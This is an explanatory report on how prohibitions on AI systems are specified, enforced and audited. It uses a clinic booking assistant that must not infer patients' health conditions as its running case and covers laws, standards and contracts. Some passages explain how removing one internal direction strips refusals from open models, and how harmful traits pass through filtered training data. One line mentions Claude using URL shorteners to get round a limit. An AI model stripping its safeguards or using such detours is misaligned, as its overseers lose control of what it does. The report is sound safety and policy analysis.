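Developers can also train a model on examples of refusing, so that the rule doesn't depend on a prompt. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a safety report published in August 2024, reports tests of this in which the model was asked to draw conclusions about a speaker from a recording of their voice. The model had to refuse to judge things that a voice cannot establish, such as intelligence, religion or criminal history, but it could answer cautiously about things a voice might reveal, such as an accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

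A ban on identifying people by voice worked better, with correct refusals rising from 83% to 98%. The tests differ, but the gap makes sense because naming someone is a clearly defined act, whereas a model has to judge case by case whether a remark about a speaker goes beyond the evidence.

Refusal training leaves the ability in place. GPT-4o had learned to refuse questions about personal attributes when they concerned voices, but in Yan and colleagues' tests it could still guess most of those attributes from ordinary text. The refusal itself can also be removed. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one direction in those numbers that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they had previously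 refused, with little damage to their other abilities. Removing the direction requires access to a model's internal numbers, which anyone can get for an open-weight model, but a clinic's patients don't have that access to a hosted one.

### Leaving a topic out of the training data

A model that has never read about a topic should have less knowledge that someone could misuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filtered models knew much less about the topic than unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats.

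The filtered models largely lack the dangerous knowledge, rather than having it and not using it. But they could still use this information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. An agent with web access could therefore recover much of what the filter removed.

Filtering training data suits specialist knowledge that most users never need, but health inferences draw on common facts, such as what metformin treats and why someone might skip breakfast before an appointment. To block these inferences, a developer would have to remove most medical writing and a good deal of ordinary conversation. The model would then be a poor assistant for a clinic, and it could still learn the patterns behind such inferences from the clinic's own bookings.

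### Erasing a concept from a model's internal numbers

Another approach leaves the training data alone and edits the numbers a model computes as it reads. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a method with a mathematical guarantee. Let *x* be the list of numbers at one layer of the model, and let *z* be the concept to erase, here 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for anyone else. A *linear* predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues prove that such a predictor, trained with any of the usual measures of error, can do no better than ignoring *x* exactly when the two groups have the same average *x*. In symbols:

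Cov(*x*, *z*) = 0

Many edits would achieve this, including replacing every number with zero. LEACE finds the one that changes *x* least on average, measured by squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

*μ* is the average of *x* over everyone. *W* rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, *P* picks out the part of the rescaled numbers that separates the two groups, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

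Suppose *x* has only two numbers, which already average zero and need no rescaling. Half the patients have diabetes. Their average *x* is (0.3, 0.4), and the other patients' average is (−0.3, −0.4).

1. The direction from one average to the other, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8).
2. For a patient with *x* = (1, 2), the amount in that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
3. LEACE subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which leaves (−0.32, 0.24).
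4. After the same edit for every patient, both groups average (0, 0).

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose some number in an edited list is 2 or −2 for patients with diabetes and 1 or −1 for everyone else, with each sign equally likely. Both groups average zero, so a linear predictor can't use the number to tell them apart, but a predictor that squares it identifies every patient with diabetes. Language models do plenty of nonlinear computation, so a later layer could still infer the diagnosis this way after erasure.

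The method also needs labelled examples, so to find the direction for diabetes, the clinics would have to assemble records showing who has it, which is the data their schema excludes. The guarantee is exact only for the examples used in the calculation, so it may hold less well for new patients. Erasure also makes more sense for a narrow task that never needs the attribute than for a booking assistant. For example, it could keep an applicant's sex out of a program that sorts CVs.

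### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering works only if someone can recognise the unwanted content. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where nobody could. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A program discarded any answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

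Teacher models passed on more worrying traits in the same way. One had learned to give harmful advice, and its student gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Ordinary models almost never gave harmful answers to such questions.

The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student started as the same model, which suggests that the lists carried no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues also prove a simplified version of the result, in which the teacher is one small training step away from a starting point it shares with the student. If the student then takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it cannot move away from the teacher's trait and usually moves closer to it.

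A company that trains a small booking model on a larger model's answers could therefore remove every mention of health from those answers and still pass on a tendency to guess at diagnoses, if both began as the same model. This extrapolates from experiments on preferences and general behaviour, which didn't test inferences about people or show that facts about a particular patient can pass through unrelated data.

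### How far to specify by prohibition

Since no method reliably makes a model obey a prohibition, developers have to decide how much to rely on prohibitions. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, argue for basing AI safety on prohibitions against violating negative rights. Negative rights protect people from interference, such as being killed or losing their property, while positive rights entitle them to something, such as education. Under this proposal, every AI system would have to respect negative rights, and its developers would choose its positive goals separately.

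Bajgar and Horenovsky favour negative rights partly because these already have broad support in law, while people disagree widely about what "human values" are. Binding international rules, they argue, need values that most countries accept. They cite a review of 84 published lists of AI principles, of which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. They also argue that rights generalise better than the usual approach to regulation, which adds a narrow rule after each problem and leaves new problems uncovered.

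Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that a phrase like "the right to liberty" is too vague to program, so they define a violation as whatever a designated system of courts would judge to be one under an agreed convention. Developers would train an AI system to predict those judgements and discard any plan that the courts would probably judge a violation, so the courts would hear only a small minority of cases. This assumes that future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions, which Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge is partly speculation. They present the proposal as one part of a solution and don't offer a technical design.

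OpenAI also keeps a set of prohibitions but wants it to be small, because a rule nobody can override may limit intellectual freedom for a very large number of people. Its March 2026 post describes the Model Spec's hard rules as "mostly prohibitive". They cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law, among other things. Most other guidance consists of defaults that developers and users can change.

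In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the result as mostly changeable defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

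Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the "red-line" principles unchanged, so the change is smaller than that summary might suggest. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), those principles begin with the statement that human safety and human rights are paramount, which is close to Bajgar and Horenovsky's starting point. Mowshowitz thinks the document is still a set of rules for action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes that constitution as a thorough explanation of its intentions and reasons, and concedes that Claude may not always live up to it.

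The rule on controlling and communicating side effects did become weaker. It used to have the highest authority, but a user can now explicitly override it. GPT should also no longer get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, a stricter limit that would cover behaviour like Claude's use of URL shorteners.

Supporters of judgement can object that prohibitions fail in cases their authors didn't foresee. The URL shorteners are a good example, since an agent can see that a detour defeats a limit only if it understands the limit's purpose. This objection applies less to Bajgar and Horenovsky's scheme than to a fixed list, because predicting a court's ruling also takes judgement. OpenAI similarly compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle unforeseen cases.

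Supporters of prohibition can reply that judgement needs a standard, and that greater intelligence doesn't supply one. OpenAI largely agrees, arguing in its March post that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. The October version also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. It says the model should raise a concern, for example about an angry email, and let the user choose.

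The remaining disagreement is mainly about who decides what counts as a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky want courts outside the company to decide, while OpenAI writes, interprets and revises its own Model Spec. This matters more to the clinic's patients than how many of the rules are phrased as prohibitions. A patient who believes the assistant gave them a worse slot because of a suspected illness can cite the Model Spec, but it provides no tribunal to rule on the complaint.

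Relying on judgement also makes it harder to forbid inferences, because a model has to infer people's intentions in order to serve them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. The spec does restrict one inference. The model may take a side when a user explicitly asks, but shouldn't assume that users want this just because they seem likely to like the answer. Mowshowitz notes that the model should also avoid overgeneralising from context or revealing private information, and should use context silently or naturally where possible. An assistant that silently offers a longer appointment to a patient who once mentioned insulin may be doing what the patient wants, but it is also acting on a health inference without the patient being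 able to tell.

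## Non-compliance clauses in standards, laws and contracts

A non-compliance clause that a patient could rely on specifies the forbidden act, the evidence that shows it, who decides, and the consequences. The clinic's clause properly covers only the forbidden act.

| Part | The clinic's clause | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | receiving an excluded field or inferring a health condition | receiving an excluded field, recording an inferred health condition, or choosing a slot because of one |
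| Evidence | not stated | stored messages and records; tests on pairs of patients who differ only in diagnosis |
| Who decides | not stated | an auditor named in the contract |
| What follows | the implementation "does not comply" | the supplier fixes the fault within 30 days or the clinics switch the assistant off |

### "MUST NOT" in technical standards

Many internet standards take their wording for requirements from Bradner (1997), *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, which defines MUST NOT as "an absolute prohibition of the specification". SHOULD NOT allows exceptions, provided the developer first understands and weighs the consequences. Bradner asks standards writers to use such words sparingly, and only where they are needed to make programs work together or to limit harmful behaviour.

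"Absolute" here means that the rule has no exceptions, but Bradner names no one to judge violations and no penalty for them. For many technical rules this hardly matters, because if a program sends malformed messages, other programs will soon reject them. Privacy rules lack this built-in correction, since a form that requests information it shouldn't will still work.

The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, contains a rule of this kind. In this protocol, a *server* offers tools, and a *client* is the application through which the user's agent reaches them. A server that needs more information partway through a task can ask the user for it through the client, which the protocol calls *elicitation*. The June 2025 version banned servers from using elicitation to request any sensitive information.

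The November 2025 version added a second way to ask users for information, and the rule now depends on which one the server uses. In *form mode*, the user fills in fields that pass through the client. In *URL mode*, the server sends a link, and the user types the secret into a web page that neither the client nor the model can read. The current text, in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), dated 28 July, states that "Servers MUST NOT use form mode elicitation to request sensitive information such as passwords". Servers must use URL mode for these and for the other items it lists, which include API keys, access tokens and payment credentials.

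The current version defines sensitive information as "secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions". This is clearer than the earlier wording but leaves out most of what people ordinarily call sensitive. For example, a server may ask for a diagnosis in a form without breaking this rule. The server can also decide whether to ask for names and email addresses, as long as the user can review the request and decline.

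In form mode, the client has fairly good evidence of a breach. It receives the server's message and a schema of the requested fields, so a field called "password" is easy to find. But the schema may include plain strings, and a server could label one "display name" and ask for the password in the accompanying message. The client has less evidence in URL mode, because the Model Context Protocol requires clients to open the page in a way that prevents them from inspecting it. This protects the user's password but also hides whatever else the page requests.

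The rule doesn't specify who decides whether a server has broken it, or what happens if it has. In practice, the client's developer has the most power to enforce it. A client may support only URL mode, and servers must not send requests in a mode the client doesn't support, so the developer can shut off form requests completely. A company that runs a directory of servers could also remove those that break the rule, much as Apple and Google blocked the NHS app's update. Users can decline a request that breaks the rule, but they have to recognise it first.

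### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act attaches fines to some forbidden inferences. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and since February 2025 point (1)(f) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, explains that several conditions must hold at once:

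1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers the emotions of an individual.
3. It infers them from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or a voice.
4. The setting is a workplace or an educational institution.
5. The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

Under the third condition, inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban, according to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5. The article bars an employer from scoring its staff's frustration from their voices, but not from their emails. On a literal reading, the employer could also transcribe a call and analyse only the words.

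That exemption depends on the guidelines, and a court could read Article 5(1)(f) more broadly. The article doesn't mention biometric data. The guidelines derive that condition by reading the ban together with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, and BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* quotes a Commission official as saying that the guidelines "are not legally binding".

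The table applies the conditions to some likely products, following the guidelines as the Future of Privacy Forum describes them.

| System | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores call-centre staff's anger from their voices | yes | biometric data, at work |
| Scores job applicants' excitement from their faces | yes | hiring counts as part of the workplace |
| Scores staff's mood from their emails | no | written text |
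| Detects angry customers on a shop's cameras | no | the ban protects staff, whom the system must not track |
| Warns a lorry driver who is getting tired | no | fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
| Transcribes meetings and can also detect emotions | unclear | emotion detection is only a secondary function |

The medical and safety exception is narrow. The guidelines limit therapeutic uses to approved medical devices and exclude general monitoring of stress or burnout from the exception. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to prevent theft or fraud. Data collected under the exception may not be used for any other purpose.

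The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether software may predict from an employee's face that they plan to resign. The Dutch data-protection authority considers intentions covered by the ban. The guidelines treat "attitude" as equivalent to emotion so that a company can't escape the ban by renaming what it measures. This sensibly addresses the paraphrasing that weakens deny-lists, but it makes the ban's scope less definite.

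Even so, an inspector can check compliance with this ban more easily than with the clinic's rule. The ban concerns systems sold or used to infer emotions, so the evidence can include a sales brochure, a settings page or a dashboard of emotion scores, and nobody has to examine a model's internal reasoning. There is much less evidence when a general-purpose assistant notices that an employee sounds upset and changes its answer without recording why.

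Practices that Article 5 does not prohibit may still break other laws. Emotion recognition from biometric data outside work and education counts as high-risk under the Act and is subject to other duties. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data-protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. The authority did not classify the voice data as biometric, but it still ordered the bank to stop the emotion analysis. Data-protection law might therefore also apply to an employer who analyses staff emails for mood, although the authority would have to weigh the facts of each case instead of applying a flat ban.

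### Inferring sensitive traits, and the bans added in 2026

Article 5(1)(g) is the Act's other main forbidden inference. It bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data in order to deduce any of these:

- race;
- political opinions;
- trade union membership;
- religious or philosophical beliefs;
- sex life or sexual orientation.

The ban has no medical or safety exception, but it excludes the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some categorising of biometric data by police. It gives a closed list of attributes that must not be inferred, whereas a ban on inferring "health conditions" would need an endless one. Health is not on the list, and a system that guessed from patients' voices who had Parkinson's disease would break neither this ban nor the one on emotions. The booking assistant falls outside both because it works from typed fields.

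In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Neither concerns inference, but their drafting deals with a question that the emotion ban leaves open, which is how to treat a system that *can* do the forbidden thing without being sold for it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the test. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

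- generating such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A company that merely uses the system breaks the ban only if it uses it for that purpose. An inspector can apply the second test for providers by trying to produce the material, repeating the attempt and examining the safeguards. A similar test would suit the transcription software that can also detect emotions, but it would suit health inferences less well. An inspector can look at an image and decide whether it is forbidden, but a model's remark that a patient should skip breakfast may or may not rest on a guess about diabetes.

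### Who enforces Article 5, and the fines

National authorities enforce the bans, and a country may divide the bans among several authorities. In Denmark, the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, supervises the ban on inferring emotions, while the data-protection authority supervises the ban on inferring traits from biometrics. A product that guessed both a worker's mood and their religion from a video would fall under both authorities. In September 2026, the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections. These included telemarketing, where companies have an interest in how their callers sound.

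The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky notes, it is whichever is lower. The difference is large:

| Company | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with €2 million turnover | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Large company with €300 million | €21 million | €35 million |
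| Large company with €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* notes that these figures are maximums and that the actual fine depends on the case. The figures are little help in estimating how likely a breach is to be fined.

### IQVIA and the terms of an authorisation

A regulator can also forbid an activity in general and then permit it on conditions. France does this for much health data, where a company must either get the CNIL's authorisation or follow one of its published frameworks. This resembles an allow-list, because a company that departs from the conditions loses its permission.

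On 26 May 2026 the CNIL fined IQVIA Operations France €5 million. The company, part of an American group, studies diseases and treatments for itself and for drug makers. The CNIL's *Health data* (2026) describes two databases that the CNIL had authorised the company to build. LRX receives data from about 14,000 pharmacies, and EMR from several thousand doctors. Together they cover tens of millions of people. *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller*, an analysis by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, identifies the fine as the CNIL's first penalty against the operator of such a database for breaching its authorisation.

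PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, gives details of the decision. These are the main terms that IQVIA broke:

| Term of the authorisation | Database | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the network so that one hacked computer does not expose the rest | both | no division |
| Analyse access logs regularly | both | checks for technical faults and a monthly look at who had connected, but nothing to detect suspicious searches by authorised staff |
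| Require a one-time code as well as a password | EMR | a username and password only |
| Give patients accurate information | EMR | a notice that data would be kept for "the duration of the studies", when the limit was ten years |
| Let patients object to the use of their data | EMR | no working procedure |

Nearly all of these are positive requirements. An inspector can show that a company doesn't use one-time codes by watching someone log in. A breach of a rule such as "staff must not look up their relatives" would have been much harder to prove. The CNIL's sanctions committee gave almost that example, describing how an employee who knew a little about a relative could reconstruct the relative's whole treatment history without setting off an alert. Log review was the safeguard most likely to show whether anyone had done so, but the logs went largely unexamined.

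The case began after the television programme *Cash Investigation* broadcast a report on the trade in patient data and the CNIL received complaints from individuals and associations. Its inspectors visited IQVIA's headquarters in July 2021 and pharmacies that autumn. The authorisation for LRX had made pharmacists responsible for handing customers a notice and displaying a poster. The four pharmacies checked on this point did neither.

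IQVIA blamed the pharmacists, but the committee held the company responsible because it controlled the processing. The standard framework IQVIA had relied on to run its own studies on the pharmacy data applies only if patients have received individual notice. Without the notices, the studies also had no legal basis, at least for data from those four pharmacies.

A separate breach concerned data that IQVIA should never have received. About 4,000 of the pharmacies had opted out of supplying the database, but their till software extracted customers' data anyway and sent it to an intermediary, which was supposed to filter it out. The committee found that the extraction broke the GDPR's rule on data protection by design despite the filter, because IQVIA set the software's specifications and could have stopped the extraction at the source.

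Late in the proceedings, IQVIA argued that none of these rules applied because its data was anonymous. In response, the official presenting the case against it used open Facebook groups for people with a rare disease to isolate a specific patient in the pharmacy database within minutes. The committee concluded that the data was only pseudonymous. It also noted that IQVIA had declared the data personal when it applied for the authorisations.

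Following the written terms would not have been a complete defence either. The 2018 authorisation for LRX did not require one-time codes. The committee accepted this but held that passwords alone no longer met the state of the art, which the GDPR requires companies to keep up with. A company that treats a list of conditions as exhaustive therefore risks breaching the general duty behind it, because the list can go out of date as what the duty requires changes.

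IQVIA told the CNIL that it had fixed the security failures on 24 March 2026, two days before its hearing and more than four and a half years after the first inspection. It had six months to fix the remaining breaches before facing a penalty of €10,000 a day, twenty times the rate the CNIL had set for the comments in Futura Internationale's files. The fine was about 0.04% of the group's annual revenue but roughly a fifth of the French subsidiary's profit for 2023. Although the clause had all four parts, enforcement was slow and depended on journalists to start it.

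### Licences and robots.txt

A contract can prohibit an inference too. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, binds users to a policy that prohibits inferring health, demographic or other sensitive information about individuals without the rights and consents that the law requires. The forbidden act is similar to the clinic's, but the exception depends on the applicable law, so the same inference may breach the licence in one country and comply with it in another.

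Meta initially decides whether a user has broken the terms. It can then end the licence, and the user must stop using the models and delete them. But people download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta cannot observe what they infer. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can examine requests and close accounts, but to do so it must read what its customers send. In both cases, someone whose health a user infers usually has no contract with the model's maker and so cannot enforce the clause.

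A website's owner can place a file named robots.txt at a standard address to tell *crawlers*, programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages not to fetch. The internet standard for these files, published in 2022, states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. A crawler that ignores them still receives the page.

The prohibition is nevertheless precise, since the file names a crawler and a set of addresses. If the crawler requests a forbidden page, the site's own log records it. This evidence works only for crawlers that identify themselves honestly, because one that gives the name of an ordinary browser looks like a human reader. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a crawler has violated the file, and the standard provides no sanction. An owner who wants one has to block the crawler or rely on other law, such as copyright. The file is still useful because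 cooperative companies can read in it what the owner wants, and companies that ignore it lose the excuse of not knowing.

### Which clauses could serve as red lines

Some researchers want a short list of prohibitions that no AI system may break. *AI red lines*, by members of a World Economic Forum expert council including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes three desirable properties for these prohibitions. *Clarity* means the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. *Obvious unacceptability* means a violation does severe harm and plainly offends social norms. *Universality* means the rule applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

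| Clause | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol: no passwords through forms | high | low; the harm comes from what happens to the password later | applies to every server, but the rule changed within months |
| AI Act: no inferring emotions at work or in education | medium | disputed; the Act allows it for customers | two settings, in the EU |
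| AI Act: no generating child sexual abuse material | high | high | an EU rule, but close to law in most countries |
| CNIL: one-time codes for a health database | high | low | one company's database |
| Llama 3: no unlawful inference of health data | low | medium | varies with local law |
| Robots.txt | high | low | each site sets its own |

Only the ban on child sexual abuse material does well on all three. Judging by the others, clarity often comes from narrowing a rule, which makes it less universal. The Model Context Protocol's rule is clear because it covers only credentials in forms, and the emotion ban is easier to apply because the guidelines exclude text from it. The World Economic Forum has the same difficulty with its own examples. It concedes that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because whether advice helps depends on what the listener already knows,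 and that defamation and discrimination laws differ between countries.

One of their examples is that AI systems must not pass private information to third parties without authorisation, unless the law requires it. This has the same weakness as the Llama clause, since what it forbids depends mostly on what counts as "private" and "authorised", which varies with the situation.

The three criteria also mainly cover the forbidden act. "Measurable" touches on evidence, but none of them covers who judges a breach or what follows from one. The requirement for one-time codes scores poorly as a red line, yet breaching it contributed to a €5 million fine because a regulator could send inspectors. Robots.txt scores higher on clarity than most laws, but no one enforces it. The paper treats enforcement separately and recommends licensing or certification before release, continuous monitoring, and fines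 or liability afterwards. It also recommends red lines that require more of developers than a simple output filter.

The clinic's ban on inferring health conditions would make a poor red line. It is unclear for the same reasons that it is hard to audit, and it could not be universal, because a system that helps doctors read scans is built to infer health conditions. The same inference is objectionable in a booking assistant because patients gave their details to get an appointment. A clause based on that objection has to name the setting and the purpose, as the emotion ban does with workplaces and schools.

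## How compliance with a prohibition can be checked

Even when a clause names the forbidden act, the setting and the purpose, someone has to check whether it has been breached. The CNIL could send inspectors into IQVIA's offices, but the clinics, their patients and most outside auditors have to rely on tests, published documents and any technical proof the supplier provides.

### What a clean test record shows

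Suppose an auditor sends the booking assistant 3,000 test requests and it never passes on a diagnosis. Let *p* be the true probability of a violation in one call. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the auditor cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

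*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to an assistant that handles a million calls a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

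The true violation rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the limit stays above zero no matter how many tests find no violations.

The limit also holds only if the auditor recognises every violation. If a checker catches only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*s* × *n*). The pattern-matching in ToolMinimize found 43.5% of direct identifiers. If a checker caught the same share of violations, the limit after 3,000 clean tests would be about 2,300 violations a day instead of 1,000. If the 3,000 requests are rewordings of 30 basic scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would raise the limit to about 10%.

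The most serious problem is that tests may differ from real use. Suppose one real patient in 100 writes a long account of an illness in the "notes" field, the assistant forwards the diagnosis in a fifth of those cases, and none of the test requests contains such an account. The assistant will pass every test while committing 2,000 violations a day. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing automated decisions for fairness, shows that an auditor who doesn't know the distribution of a platform's real data gets a biased estimate of how its model behaves. It proposes that the platform and the auditor cooperate, which helps only if the platform is willing. Even a perfect sample of ordinary requests leaves out attackers, who search for wording that makes the assistant violate the prohibition.

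An auditor can also test a ban on *acting* on an inference by comparing patients who differ only in their diagnosis, but detecting small effects requires large samples. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 requests with diabetes in the file and 1,000 without, and about half of each group gets a morning slot. Chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 4 percentage points, so an assistant that gave morning slots to 52% of diabetic patients and 50% of the others would probably pass.

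### Comparing declared and actual data flows

An auditor can find some breaches just by reading, because an agent's tools come with schemas that anyone can compare with what the provider says it collects. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that use outside services through Actions. They started with about 343,000 GPTs, most of them catalogued by April 2024, and kept the 5,286 that had at least one Action and a schema they could reliably read. These schemas contained 44,102 parameters, or fields, of which the researchers labelled 775 by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

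About 35% of the parameters could carry sensitive or identifying data. The definition is broad, since it includes 2,493 parameters for the user's language and 2,568 for web addresses. Without those two categories, the share is 23%. The 5,083 parameters in the largest category could receive a user's whole message or conversation. Another 779 are for passwords and 98 for medical history.

Carrillo and colleagues then checked whether each GPT's privacy policy mentioned the data its Actions could send.

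| Disclosure in the privacy policy | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 792 | 15.0% |
| Partial or vague | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| Missing, unusable or silent about the data | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| Not analysed because the policy was not in English | 232 | 4.4% |

Even the 15% figure overstates compliance, because 753 of the 792 GPTs with complete disclosure sent no personal data. Only 39 collected personal data and fully disclosed it. Some creators had apparently treated the policy as just a form field to fill in, and 142 links led to the Canadian government's website.

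A schema shows what a tool *can* receive, and the model may send less. To see what it sends in practice, Carrillo and colleagues copied three Actions, ran them on their own servers and recorded what arrived:

- A weather tool received only the location the user had typed.
- A CV builder received everything in the prompt that fitted one of its many fields.
- The third tool asked for the user's original text, and its description told the model to mask sensitive details such as names. The full prompt arrived unmasked.

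Three tools are too few to estimate a rate, but the last result matters for anyone who writes a prohibition into a field's description. Some GPT creators had done this, apparently believing that ChatGPT would remove the data before it reached them.

This kind of audit follows data only as far as the outside services that receive it, and the study did not cover how long those services kept the data or what they did with it. A tool can also disclose everything it collects and still break the clinics' contract, because its policy can declare a diagnosis field that the contract excludes. The clinics' auditor would do better to compare each tool's schema with the list of permitted fields, which takes minutes and needs no classifier.

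Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, checked whether GPTs collected data that their functions didn't require. Of 1,568 GPTs with external services, 738 collected users' queries, but only eight collected unnecessary personal data, such as email addresses. This is weak evidence that over-collection is rare, because a language model judged what was necessary from each GPT's instructions and schema. A service that receives the whole query can also obtain an email address without a field for it.

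### Auditing minimisation from outside

In *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2021) describe a test of whether a model needs a field. It doesn't require seeing inside the model or trusting the company's account of its purpose. It suits programs that sort cases into categories. Suppose the clinics use one to predict which patients will miss their appointments from their age band, service and postcode.

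1. The auditor runs a sample of records through the program and notes the predictions.
2. The auditor gives every record the same postcode and runs them again.
3. The share of predictions that change measures how much the program needed the real postcodes.
4. The auditor repeats this for each possible postcode, and then for each value of the other fields.

If *Ŷ*(*X*) is the prediction for a random record *X*, the instability for field *f* and constant *b* is:

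β(*f*, *b*) = Pr[*Ŷ*(*X*) ≠ *Ŷ*(*X* with *f* set to *b*)]

A program satisfies minimisation at level β if replacing any one field with any constant value changes at least a fraction β of its predictions. If replacing every postcode with the same one changes only 4 predictions in 1,000, the program fails at the 1% level, and the clinics have a reason to stop collecting postcodes.

Trying every combination is slow. It took about 14 million queries for a model that used five census fields to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Rastegarpanah and colleagues instead keep a running estimate for every field and constant, and use most of their queries on those that look least necessary. In their three test systems, this method gave the same result as the exhaustive search with less than 5% of the queries. They also built a system that collected one field and ignored it, and the audit detected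 this in all 20 runs.

The audit changes one field at a time, which can give misleading results. Suppose the program asks for both postcode and travel distance, and flags a patient if either suggests a long journey. Giving everyone a nearby postcode changes almost nothing, because the program still flags the same patients by distance, and the same happens if everyone is given a short distance instead. Both fields look unnecessary, although the program needs one of them. Rastegarpanah and colleagues leave testing combinations of fields to future work.

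The audit measures whether a model *uses* a field, but the legal test is whether the purpose requires it. The Dutch tax authority's system treated nationality as a sign of risk, so replacing everyone's nationality could have changed many of its outcomes, and the field would then have passed as necessary. The audit is good at finding data that a system collects for no reason, but it cannot show whether a reason for using data is legitimate.

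A language model can give different answers to the same request, so an auditor would first have to measure how often the outcome changes across identical requests, and then count only changes above that rate.

*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) describes it as still unclear how an audit can verify minimisation, since nobody knows in advance which inputs a model's decision requires. It proposes editing a trained model to switch off as many inputs as possible, and scoring the result by how many remain. That score depends only on the model's structure, so an inspector with access to the model could confirm that an excluded field is disconnected from it without running any queries. The inspector would still have to check whether a remaining field was a proxy for the excluded one, such as postcode for nationality.

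### Proving what a model was not trained on

The clinics might also forbid their supplier from training models on patients' messages. A breach would not show up in any booking, so the clinics would have to look for evidence in the model or in records of its training.

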